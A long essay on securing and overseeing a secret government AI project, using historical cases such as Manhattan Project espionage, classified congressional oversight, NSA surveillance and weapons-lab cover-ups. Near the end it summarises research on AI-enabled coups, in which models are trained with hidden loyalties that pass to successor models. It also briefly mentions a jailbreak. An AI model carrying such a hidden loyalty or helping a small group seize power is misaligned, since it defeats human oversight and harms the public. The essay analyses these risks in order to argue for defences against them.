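The historian David Holloway has estimated that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence from the American project, so espionage saved perhaps two or three years. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview*, he stresses that the country already had strong physicists, who could use what the spies sent and would have continued more slowly without it. Other historians are less willing to name a figure. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, notes that Soviet scientists repeated all the work independently, which makes the time saved hard to measure. Michael Gordin has questioned whether espionage saved any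 time, given how laboriously the scientists checked the stolen data, though he agrees that it spared them a great deal of uncertainty. Nobody can test the estimate of two or three years, but it is reasonable because checking a design is usually easier than inventing one.

The bomb's design was also only a small part of the job. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would find enough uranium. By 1951 the Soviet programme involved more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium. A hundred tons of uranium oxide that Soviet scientists found in Germany reportedly saved a year in building the first Soviet experimental reactor.

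American experts nonetheless overestimated how long their monopoly would last. According to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Compton told a reporter in 1948 that the Soviet Union would need until at least 1952 to build a bomb, and that he would not be surprised if it took until 1970. People inside a closed project can easily overestimate their lead, because they know how hard their own work was but know little about what rivals have done or stolen.

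### The Smyth Report

Some of the most useful information reached Moscow legally. In August 1945, days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published a technical history of the project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. It explained which methods of producing bomb material had worked and roughly how, but left out the details of bomb design.

Smyth had begun the report in 1944. In an account published by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, he recalled that officials set criteria for what he could include and that a reviewer then checked the final draft paragraph by paragraph. On 2 August 1945, four days before Hiroshima, American leaders and British representatives were still arguing over whether to release the report, with the British strongly resisting. President Truman made the final decision after both bombs had fallen.

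Smyth justified publication on democratic grounds. In a passage of his report quoted by the University of Utah, he wrote that the people of a free country should debate such questions and decide them through their representatives, so they had to know the facts. Groves had a more practical motive. Tens of thousands of former employees and many reporters were about to start talking, and an official account would make clear what they could and could not discuss. He also thought that the Soviet Union would soon learn the broad outline anyway.

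Soviet officials quickly translated the Smyth Report and published it widely. They learned from it how large the American effort had been and used it as a checklist of problems to solve. Thousands of engineers new to nuclear energy learned the basics from it. The translators also compared editions. The first American printing mentioned that waste products had nearly stopped the reactors at Hanford, the plutonium production site. A later American edition dropped that sentence, but the Russian edition kept it, even though it claimed to follow the later one.

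Groves believed the valuable secrets lay in technical details, while his critics believed the outline would save a rival more time. Gordin thinks the critics were mostly right. Even so, Soviet spies had already delivered much of the detail that the censors removed, and the Smyth report gave citizens a factual basis for the post-war debate about who should control atomic energy. Those citizens learned about the bomb, however, only after the government had used it. An AI project could publish a similar account with similar risks. If it disclosed that a particular training method worked, even without instructions, a rival would know where to spend its computing power. Describing a model's dangerous behaviour and saying who approved its use would usually give away much less.

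### What carries over to AI

Stolen model weights are more immediately useful than a stolen bomb design. Soviet engineers who had the design still had to build reactors and produce plutonium, whereas a thief with the weights needs only enough chips to run them. But weights are too large to memorise, so bandwidth caps and searches can keep them on site, which those measures cannot do for ideas. An isolated facility may therefore protect weights considerably better than Los Alamos protected the bomb design.

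Methods are closer to what Fuchs stole. He had worked out part of the secret himself, so he did not have to break into anything. Compartmentation limited what some of the other spies could give away. Carr and McGehee conclude that Seborer had only a limited view of the project, though he probably knew a considerable amount about the firing circuits. But a need-to-know rule could not have kept the implosion design from Fuchs, because he needed it for his job. The same applies to the researchers who invent a new training method, and they would be the most valuable recruits for a foreign intelligence service.

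People also take what they know with them when they leave. In 1948, two years after a conference at Los Alamos on the hydrogen bomb, Fuchs, by then in Britain, passed an account of its ideas to Moscow. AI researchers often move between companies, and many already know most of what their employers would want to protect. A government that sealed a project today would face Bush's dilemma of whether to admit people it did not fully trust or leave them outside with what they knew.

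Some of what spies learn is hard to pass on, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which experiments are worth trying. Getting enough computing power is another obstacle for whoever steals the research, much as getting uranium was for Stalin. Groves tried to corner the world's uranium supply and claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled 90 per cent of all uranium and thorium. Soviet prospectors then found large deposits in eastern Germany. Controls on materials, like secrecy, delayed the Soviet bomb without preventing it. Wellerstein thinks well-informed generals such as Groves understood this and wanted secrecy to make a rival's bomb slower and more expensive to build. A sealed AI project should likewise be judged by how much time it gains and what the country does with that time.

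### Copying a model from its answers

Unlike Los Alamos, AI companies sell their product to the public. A rival can send a released model a very large number of questions and train its own model to produce similar answers. This technique, known as distillation, does not reproduce the original weights, and the copy may be worse in areas the questions did not cover. But it can transfer skills that were expensive to develop, and the rival does not need access to the site where the model was made.

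On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service. In talks that July, Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

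People close to the matter disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with US models. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed US official said Washington saw it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Neither account includes public evidence that would settle the question, and both sides have an interest in the answer.

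A sealed development site would do less than its supporters hope under either account. If Chinese companies are advancing mainly through distillation, they are learning from models that American companies have released, and guards around the laboratory would not stop them. If they rely more on their own research, they would keep advancing without stolen secrets. Isolation would still protect a model before its release, along with any methods that its answers do not reveal. Protection before release matters more as companies keep their best models for internal use.

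A developer can make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts, limiting how many questions a customer may ask, or hiding the model's written reasoning. To rule out distillation by outsiders, it would have to refuse them all access. Independent researchers, reporters and ordinary users could then no longer test the model themselves, and such testing is one of the main ways the public now learns what these systems can do.

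### One project or several

Supporters of a national project also argue that the government could guard one site more easily than several competing companies. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine this claim in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note they describe as rough. A merger would leave fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to protect. The combined project would also have more money than any one company and closer access to the government's security expertise.

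However, a single project would be a more valuable target, so China might attack it harder and sooner, before its defences were ready. It would not necessarily be easier to defend, because some weaknesses grow with the number of people and buildings, and a very large project could have more of both than the companies it replaced. Hadshar and Davidson think the weights would be harder to steal but the motive to steal them would be stronger, and they do not know which effect would be larger. They expect centralisation to protect better against less capable thieves than against China, which has the skill and the strongest reason to persist.

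Hadshar and Davidson also think the government could provide or require strong security at several companies. Critics answer that a thief would choose the worst-defended one. If three companies hold equally good models and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of having its weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. A single project would then be safer even if its greater appeal to thieves doubled its own risk to 20 per cent.

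However, the assumptions favour the critics. A thief who steals the model of a company that is a year behind gains much less than one who steals the best model. The objection is stronger for methods, since researchers change jobs and several companies may know the same secret. But a merger would not reduce the number of people who know the secret unless the new project dismissed some of them or kept them apart. It could also give one spy access to discoveries previously held by three separate companies. The Manhattan Project was a single programme, and Soviet intelligence still had sources at several of its sites.

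The weakest-link argument is therefore a good reason to set a high minimum standard for every company with a frontier model, but a weaker reason to merge them. Merging them would also remove a check on misconduct. Hadshar and Davidson point out that rivals have the expertise to recognise misconduct in another developer's work and an incentive to expose it. They tentatively think centralisation would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power in one organisation.

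## Oversight by legislatures and courts when work is classified

A merged AI project would have no rival developer to expose its misconduct, so Congress and the courts would have to expose more of it themselves. Both normally rely on public information.

### How Congress controls an ordinary programme

A committee first writes the law that creates a programme and limits what it may do. Each year the agency in charge justifies its budget request, and Congress approves money for it under a named heading. Officials, critics and independent experts testify at committee hearings. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, checks the programme's accounts and performance and publishes its findings. Reporters and voters react, and Congress may then change the law or cut the money. Anyone the programme has harmed can sue.

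Classification weakens nearly every step.

| Step | Ordinary programme | Classified programme |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A named budget line | A sum inside a larger or vaguely worded line |
| Hearings | Officials and critics testify in public | Officials testify in private; critics may not know the programme exists |
| Audits | Published reports | Few auditors with the right clearances, and secret reports |
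| Votes | Every member can study the programme | Most members rely on a few colleagues |
| Public reaction | Press coverage, letters, elections | None until a leak or declassification |
| Lawsuits | Injured people can demand documents | Injured people may be unable to prove what happened to them |

Classification probably harms oversight most by preventing public reaction. Members of Congress have little time and want voters to see their work, so few will spend months in a secure reading room studying a programme their constituents have never heard of.

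The courts have mostly stayed out of disputes over secret budgets. The Constitution requires the government to publish regular accounts of public money, and a taxpayer, William Richardson, sued to make it publish the CIA's. The Supreme Court ruled in 1974 that he lacked standing because he had not suffered the kind of personal injury required to sue. This leaves Congress to decide how much secret spending to accept.

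### Two billion dollars without a hearing

In December 1942 Vannevar Bush advised President Roosevelt that having to defend the atomic bomb's budget before an appropriations committee "would be ruinous to the essential secrecy". *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) explains that Roosevelt paid for the early work from discretionary funds. Later the Army hid the money in its own large wartime appropriations, under headings such as "Expediting Production".

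Members of Congress noticed the Manhattan Project's construction sites despite the secrecy. In June 1943, Senator Harry Truman, who chaired a committee investigating waste in war production, asked about a huge plant in Washington state. Secretary of War Henry Stimson told him by telephone that it was part of an important secret project, and Truman withdrew the question. He learned what the plant was for only after he became president in April 1945. Representative Albert Engel of Michigan threatened to raise the matter on the House floor, but he also eventually backed down.

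By 1944 the Manhattan Project's spending had become too large to hide without help from congressional leaders. Stimson and his colleagues briefed three House leaders in February and four senators in June. As Wellerstein describes it, the politicians' job was to approve further requests and keep other members quiet. They had no experts of their own, and they could hardly threaten to refuse the money because they couldn't explain the refusal to anyone.

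Bush had a point, since a normal budget hearing would have revealed the secret to dozens of people during the war. But the cost rose from his first estimate of $400 million to about $2 billion without anyone in Congress asking why. The purpose changed too. Scientists had begun the work because they feared a German bomb, and the government used the bomb they built against Japan, which had none. Fewer than a dozen people discussed wartime policy for the bomb.

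An AI project might not need hidden appropriations, because companies would supply much of the capital in the public-private partnership that both Aschenbrenner and the Gladstone report expect. Even a fully informed Congress would then have less power to stop the project by refusing to fund it.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

After the war, Congress gave nuclear weapons to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created a joint committee to oversee it. The committee had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five members from each chamber belonging to the same party. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The committee had its own cleared staff and secret files, and it could summon witnesses. Unlike other joint committees, it could also send bills directly to both chambers, and by the 1960s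 it had to authorise the commission's whole budget.

These powers sometimes worked well. In late 1960 committee members and Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist, toured European bases where the United States kept nuclear weapons for its allies' use. At a base in Germany they found a single young American sentry with a rifle guarding nuclear-armed aircraft. Agnew then looked into a coded lock that could stop anyone from arming a weapon without permission. The committee sent President Kennedy a secret report early in 1961, and in June 1962 he ordered such locks for weapons in Europe. The public knew almost nothing about the problem and could hardly press for a fix, so reform depended on the committee's access and Agnew's expertise.

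The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy promoted the industry it was supposed to check. Its leaders pressed for the hydrogen bomb, nuclear submarines and more reactors. Its members included senators from New Mexico, Washington and Tennessee, the states with Los Alamos, Hanford and Oak Ridge, where many voters owed their jobs to the programme. Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal's *Government of the Atom* (1963) judged it probably the most powerful congressional committee in American history. Few other members of Congress could challenge its technical claims because they had not seen the evidence. As public concern about reactor safety grew, Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and in 1977 it abolished the Joint Committee.

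The charge of capture therefore seems largely fair, but a weaker committee would probably have missed the lone sentry. The main mistake was giving one committee a near-monopoly on the secrets. A second committee with the same access and no interest in expansion could have contradicted the first.

### The present system of cleared oversight

The Pentagon protects its most sensitive work in special access programs, which add restrictions to the usual clearances, such as limiting access to named people. The law requires it to report on these programs every year to the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses, and normally to notify them 30 days before starting a new one. The Secretary of Defense can waive the full reporting if it would harm national security. The details of a "waived" program then go only to the chair and senior minority member of each committee, who are eight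 of the 535 voting members of Congress.

A Senate investigation of abuses by the CIA, FBI and NSA led to permanent intelligence committees, in the Senate in 1976 and the House in 1977. Inspectors general work inside the agencies and can see most records. The CIA's director may stop an inspector general's investigation to protect vital security interests but must tell the intelligence committees. Since 1978 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has reviewed requests to monitor suspected spies and terrorists in the United States. Its judges usually hear only from the government's lawyers.

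The owner of a sealed AI project determines which of these bodies would oversee it. The special access rules cover the Pentagon, and a similar law covers the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons agency. The intelligence committees would have the strongest claim to oversee a project at the NSA. A private company that isolated its own site to meet the SL5 standard would come under none of these overseers because its secrets would be commercial, so the site could be as isolated as a classified programme without having any cleared overseer.

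### NSA surveillance after 2001

On 4 October 2001 President Bush authorised the NSA to intercept without warrants some international communications of people in the United States, and to collect records of domestic calls and emails in bulk. Officials told the senior members of the intelligence committees about the programme, but at the surveillance court they told only the presiding judge.

After a briefing in July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the Democratic vice chairman of the Senate committee, wrote by hand to Vice President Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult staff. He therefore felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the activities. The White House could still say that it had informed Congress. Rockefeller locked away a copy of the letter and published it only after *The New York Times* revealed the warrantless interceptions in December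 2005.

The revelation briefly made the courts more useful. In 2006, a federal judge ordered the Justice Department to process requests for the programme's legal justification faster, so that the records could inform hearings in Congress. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) cites this order as a precedent for its case about AI. But the bulk collection of phone records was still secret, and from May 2006 it continued with the surveillance court's approval.

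In early 2009 the court learned that the NSA had been breaking the court's rules since the program began. The agency had been checking incoming phone records against a list of about 17,800 numbers, fewer than 2,000 of which met the legal standard. The agency said that no single person had had a complete technical understanding of the system. Judge Reggie Walton then required it to seek permission for each search for months. The court had the power to act, but it learned of the violations from the government almost three years after they began.

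Some members of Congress also knew about the phone records but could not say so publicly. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir." Wyden knew this was false, but correcting it in public would have disclosed classified information. Three months later the contractor Edward Snowden leaked an order from the surveillance court.

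Before the leak, the Supreme Court had rejected a challenge to a related programme because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government was monitoring them. After the leak, a federal appeals court ruled that the bulk collection of phone records went beyond what the law allowed, and Congress ended the collection in 2015. Supporters pointed out that more than a dozen judges had approved the collection, but the surveillance court did not write a full opinion explaining why it was legal until August 2013. An independent federal privacy board found no terrorism investigation in which the records had made a concrete difference.

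### The Senate study of CIA detention

The CIA began holding terrorism suspects in secret prisons in 2002 and used brutal interrogation methods on some of them. It briefed the leaders of the intelligence committees, but most committee members learned of the programme only in September 2006, on the day the president made it public. In late 2007 reporters revealed that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. The Senate intelligence committee investigated the destruction, then voted 14 to 1 in March 2009 to study the whole programme.

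Unlike Rockefeller in 2003, the committee had staff who could study the classified records. Over several years, a small team worked through more than six million pages of CIA documents and compared internal cables with what the agency had told Congress, the White House and the Justice Department. They concluded that the CIA had inaccurately described how severe its interrogation methods were and what they achieved. They also counted 119 detainees and found that the agency had wrongfully held at least 26 of them.

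The CIA accepted some criticism of its management but denied that it had systematically misled anyone, and it maintained that the programme had produced useful intelligence. Republican members objected that the staff had interviewed none of the people involved. A criminal investigation had prevented interviews, so the staff used records of earlier ones. Documents are good evidence of what the agency knew and told others, but weaker evidence of why people acted as they did.

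Senate Intelligence Committee staff investigating the CIA's detention and interrogation programme had to read the agency's records on computers in a building it controlled. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that five agency employees had improperly gained access to the committee's part of the network, and the director, John Brennan, apologised. An AI company could similarly intrude on inspectors' work if they read test results on its isolated network.

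The committee approved the study in December 2012 but did not release its summary of about 500 pages until December 2014, after months of argument over deletions. The full text, of more than 6,700 pages, is still classified. In 2015, six years after the prisons closed, Congress limited interrogators to the methods in a public Army manual. It cited no secret evidence, since the summary had already made the case public.

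### What separates an overseer from a witness

Staff and records explain most of the difference between Rockefeller's briefing and the detention study. The agency chooses what goes into a briefing, but someone with the original documents can find what it left out. The Joint Committee's trip with Agnew showed that expertise matters too. To oversee AI work, a committee would need people who can read test results and tell whether a developer ran the right tests.

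Overseers of AI might have a fuller history to inspect than the CIA's cables provided, because much of the work takes place on computers that can log every training run, test and use of a model. But the CIA's destruction of videotapes suggests that the law would have to forbid deleting these logs, and compartmentation could still scatter the history among many people.

Cleared overseers also need a way to tell others what they have found. Under Senate rules, the intelligence committee can vote to disclose classified information, and the full Senate can decide the matter if the president objects, though the Senate has never used this procedure to override a president. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate, but their colleagues can remove them from the committee. Staff and officials don't have this immunity and depend on the limited legal protection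 for intelligence whistleblowers. A member who can't publish can still block a nomination or withhold money, though this works poorly when other members don't know the reason.

### Secret reviews of AI models in 2026

The federal government now reviews some frontier models before their release and keeps much of the process secret. President Trump set up this review on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He ordered a classified set of tests for advanced cyber abilities and put the NSA's director in charge of deciding which models count as "covered". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before giving them to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

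A week later, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a report that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to pause its public reports on models. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He called the NSA's expertise critical but asked that CAISI keep working alongside the agency and publish where possible, because outside researchers and companies learn from CAISI's findings and had used them, for example, to avoid insecure Chinese models.

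The government soon acted without a company's agreement as well. On 12 June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with an export-control directive, according to Protect Democracy, a non-profit group. The directive barred foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after private negotiations. Five senators wrote in a letter of 3 August (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) that the undisclosed security concern behind the directive had turned out to be a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards.

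The five included Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. They asked which officials decided, by what standards and under what law, and whether companies could appeal. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Even a member with Warner's access had to ask these basic questions by open letter.

The White House finished its voluntary AI framework by 1 August but declined to publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the tests and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. An official told Axios that the government did not have to "broadcast" the framework just because it was unclassified. Press accounts cited by Protect Democracy describe a review of closed-source models in a high-security environment that logs everyone who uses them and limits access even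 for the developer's own staff.

Several large developers saw the framework before the public did. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among those that discussed it with officials on 4 August. Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other groups on the left and right later asked the president to release it (ARI, 2026). They accepted that some parts might need to stay secret, but argued that Congress could not write good AI law without seeing the rest. They also warned that rules known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller ones.

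### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The group's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that officials who have already retaliated against AI companies should not choose in secret whose models may be released. Its lawyers wanted the records quickly because each new model was reviewed under rules that nobody could examine in time.

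The first batch arrived within two weeks. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that its 132 pages were almost entirely blacked out. They disclosed little except that two senior White House technology officials had taken part in the discussions.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reported that on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 further records it had found. One was a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides.

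The government withheld the seven pages under exemptions for classified information, material that other laws protect, and internal deliberations. The first exemption is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August that the framework was unclassified. The document might include a classified threshold, or someone might have classified it later. A judge can read the pages privately and order the release of any part that is not exempt, although judges usually defer to the government on what needs to be secret. The lawsuit at least forced officials to list their records and defend each refusal, which a request from an ordinary member of Congress would not have done.

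Other critics have focused on who checks the NSA. FAS's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no one outside the process can catch errors. In October, Johnson's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026) reported that Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds, one from each party, wanted federal safety standards and independent testing.

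The administration instead created another executive body, the Super Intelligence Force. CBS News covered the announcement on 4 October in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the force, and one of his vice chairs is building a system for companies to report breaches and other incidents to the government. The force's leaders have warned companies not to delay these reports. The force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Officials should learn more about the companies from the reporting system, but it does not by itself give Congress any information about those officials.

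### The NSA and encryption

On 6 December 2026 Axios reported that the secret reviews went further than the public knew and that the government had rejected or pulled back several models (*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reposted on the forum LessWrong by interstice, 2026). It also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

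The security case for keeping the encryption problem quiet is strong. Encryption protects bank transfers, private messages and government secrets, and replacing it takes time. An early announcement would have shown other states where to look. Intelligence officials also feared that China might steal the work from the companies, whose defences are probably well below SL5. After some months of secrecy, the NSA publicly urged organisations to upgrade and issued instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic then disclosed that they had independently found weaknesses in some current encryption, though not in the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. Security researchers similarly give defenders time to fix ordinary software flaws before publishing them. Axios called the government's handling "smart, proactive thinking", which seems right for the encryption work.

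A similar argument supports keeping test thresholds secret. A developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to score just below the limit, and publishing the tests might reveal what American hackers can do. Axios also considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to do this testing.

These arguments do not explain why the rejections themselves must be secret. The executive order does not give officials the power to reject a model, so they must have used another power or obtained the company's consent. After 12 June, a company may well consent to an informal request because it expects an export control if it refuses. The five senators had asked about this kind of pressure in August. If outsiders don't know which models the government stopped, they cannot tell whether it treated Anthropic, which it was also fighting in court over military contracts, the same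 way as other companies. They also cannot tell whether it approved a dangerous model.

Courts have little chance to review officials' secret decisions to block a model. A customer who never learns of the decision cannot sue over it, and the developer has reasons not to complain. By contrast, after the public directive in June, the company Legion LegalTech sued the government within eleven days. Axios did not report whether the congressional intelligence committees knew of the rejections.

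The surveillance court offers a partial precedent for reform. Since 2015 the government has had to publish yearly statistics on secret surveillance and review the court's most important opinions for release. It could be similarly open about AI without showing attackers how to break encryption, by publishing how many models it has asked companies to change or withhold, which legal power it used and how a company can appeal.

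### AI-enabled power grabs

Weak oversight could do much more harm with AI than with surveillance. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that advanced AI could let a very small group seize control of a state. Anyone who attempts a coup today needs soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and their refusal can defeat it. In Moscow in August 1991, elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. If AI systems could do most of these people's work, a leader would need far fewer people to cooperate.

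Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this might happen. A head of state could deploy military and administrative systems that openly put his orders above the law. A developer's leaders, or an insider, could train a hidden loyalty into a model that other institutions then adopt, and the model might pass that loyalty on when it helps to build its successors. A small group could also keep the best models to itself and use them to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons while everyone else had much weaker ones.

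A sealed site's access controls and two-person rules guard against a lone employee but do little against the people in charge of the site, who control access to the training records and can reserve the results for themselves. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend combining strong security with audits for hidden loyalties, rules that make AI systems refuse to help with a coup, and access to advanced capabilities for several independent institutions. They also advise governments to avoid a single centralised project unless it is needed to reduce other risks.

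The argument depends on AI being able to replace a large share of the people governments rely on, and on armies and ministries trusting it with that work. Soldiers still control most weapons, and even a very capable model would need factories, vehicles and time. No one has attempted a coup of this kind, so estimates of its likelihood are guesses. However, AI would only have to replace enough of the people who might refuse to take part, not every soldier. Military use of commercial models and months of internal deployment already meet some of the scenario's conditions.

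Unlike budget reviewers, cleared overseers trying to prevent a power grab would need to know who can use the strongest models and for what, whether anyone has weakened the models' refusals, and who can change the training data. They would need more than one source for this information, because the president controls most classification and might be among the people under suspicion. A statutory board could be another source if its members had secure terms. Members of such a board or of a congressional committee would have to be able to raise the alarm within days. The Senate published the summary of its detention study more than five years after the study began, and control of a project whose models improve every few months could change long before a study like that was finished.

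## How closed laboratories hide safety failures, and who has inspected them

Congressional overseers of a secret programme rely mainly on what the people running it choose to record and report. In nuclear and biological weapons laboratories, those people often left out accidents. Some serious failures stayed secret for more than ten years, and several became known only because contamination had spread beyond the site.

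### Why bad news stays inside

From 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission both made America's nuclear weapons and decided whether its plants were safe. The Department of Energy later inherited both jobs. A manager who shut down a plant over a leak would miss a production target, and the superiors who had set the target would judge whether the shutdown had been necessary. In most industries an outside regulator can overrule managers' superiors, but few people outside the weapons programme had the clearance to inspect its plants.

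The Atomic Energy Commission could also classify documents for reasons unrelated to foreign spies. In April 1947 one of its officials, Colonel O. G. Haywood, told staff to keep secret any documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Outsiders who know only that a document is secret cannot tell whether it was classified to protect the country or the people who wrote it.

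Closed laboratories can hide safety failures even when their managers are honest. People get used to a hazard they work with every day, and compartmentation can stop an engineer at one plant from learning that the same part has failed at another.

Physical isolation makes some accidents less deadly. The Army chose to make plutonium at Hanford partly because few people lived nearby. Open laboratories have accidents too. In June 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax. But it announced the mistake within a week of discovering it and published an investigation a month later, so other laboratories could check their own procedures.

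### Hanford and Rocky Flats

On the night of 2 December 1949, operators at Hanford deliberately released radioactive iodine in an experiment called the Green Run. Used reactor fuel contains iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland and loses half its radioactivity every eight days. Operators normally let fuel cool for about 90 days before dissolving it to extract plutonium, by which time less than 1/2,000 of the iodine remained. For the Green Run, they dissolved it after only 16 days, when about a quarter remained, and bypassed the equipment that cleaned the exhaust. The experiment released about 8,000 curies of iodine-131, compared with roughly 20 in the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

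In the Green Run, Hanford released radioactive iodine so that the Air Force could practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants from the air. Nobody warned the people living downwind. They found out in 1986, after local campaigners and reporters pressured the Department of Energy into publishing about 19,000 pages of Hanford records. A later reconstruction estimated that Hanford's ordinary operations had released about 90 times as much iodine as the Green Run by 1951.

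The harm is hard to measure. Researchers examined about 3,400 people who had lived near Hanford as young children, and reported in 2002 that those with higher estimated doses had no more thyroid disease than those with lower ones. They estimated the doses from old records and families' memories of how much milk each child drank, so they could have missed a small effect. If residents had known about the iodine at the time, they could have avoided local milk, and doctors could have measured the iodine before it decayed.

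The Rocky Flats plant, near Denver, shaped plutonium into bomb cores. After a serious fire there in May 1969, Edward Martell, a chemist at an independent research centre nearby, sampled soil outside the fence and found plutonium. The Atomic Energy Commission confirmed his finding but traced most of the plutonium to drums of waste oil that had leaked for years, rather than to the fire. The neighbours had not known about the drums, although plant staff had.

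On 6 June 1989 more than 70 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the Rocky Flats nuclear weapons plant, which another part of the federal government owned. The raid was possible partly because a federal court had ruled in 1984 that hazardous-waste law applied to nuclear weapons sites. Neither agency had a production target to meet. The plant's operator, Rockwell International, pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten environmental offences and paid $18.5 million. Members of the grand jury also wanted to charge individuals, including government officials, but prosecutors refused, and the judge kept part of the jurors' report secret. State health officials have generally estimated that the cancer risk to neighbours was small. In 2016 nearby property owners settled a lawsuit over the contamination for $375 million.

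### The Sverdlovsk anthrax release

On 2 April 1979 a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. Some well-qualified outsiders found the official explanation plausible, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and expert on biological weapons, who held that view through much of the 1980s.

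In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak, and Meselson took a team to the city. They mapped where the victims had been during the day on 2 April. Most had been in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory, downwind that day, and farm animals had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away. Two local pathologists had kept tissue samples, which showed that victims had inhaled the spores. The team published its findings in 1994. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme, later wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and nobody had replaced it, but he had heard this second-hand.

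Some victims fell ill weeks after breathing in the spores, so promptly giving antibiotics to everyone downwind would probably have saved lives. Officials instead warned people about meat, and this cover story probably made the accident deadlier. It also protected the people responsible and increased Western suspicion that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty against biological weapons.

### Anthrax from American laboratories

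In September and October 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. The spores belonged to a strain that scientists studied at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID), at Fort Detrick in Maryland. The FBI first pursued Steven Hatfill, who had worked there, and in 2008 the government paid him a $5.8 million settlement. The government then concluded that Bruce Ivins, a USAMRIID microbiologist who had helped the FBI analyse the letters, had sent them alone. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors charged him.

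The case against Ivins is substantial but unproven, and no court ever tested the evidence. The FBI had genetically linked the spores to a flask he kept, but other people had access to it, and other laboratories held samples from it. A committee of the National Research Council reported in 2011 that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from, and in 2014 the Government Accountability Office criticised the FBI's statistics. The Justice Department maintained that its case also rested on other evidence, such as the hours Ivins had spent alone in the laboratory at night before the mailings.

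USAMRIID had poor control of its anthrax, whoever sent the letters. In December 2001 Ivins found what he thought was contamination outside the containment area, cleaned it up with bleach and did not report it for months. In 2009 the institute counted its stocks and found more than 9,000 vials that were not in its database. Guards and staff vetting would not reveal that a vial was missing if nobody had recorded it.

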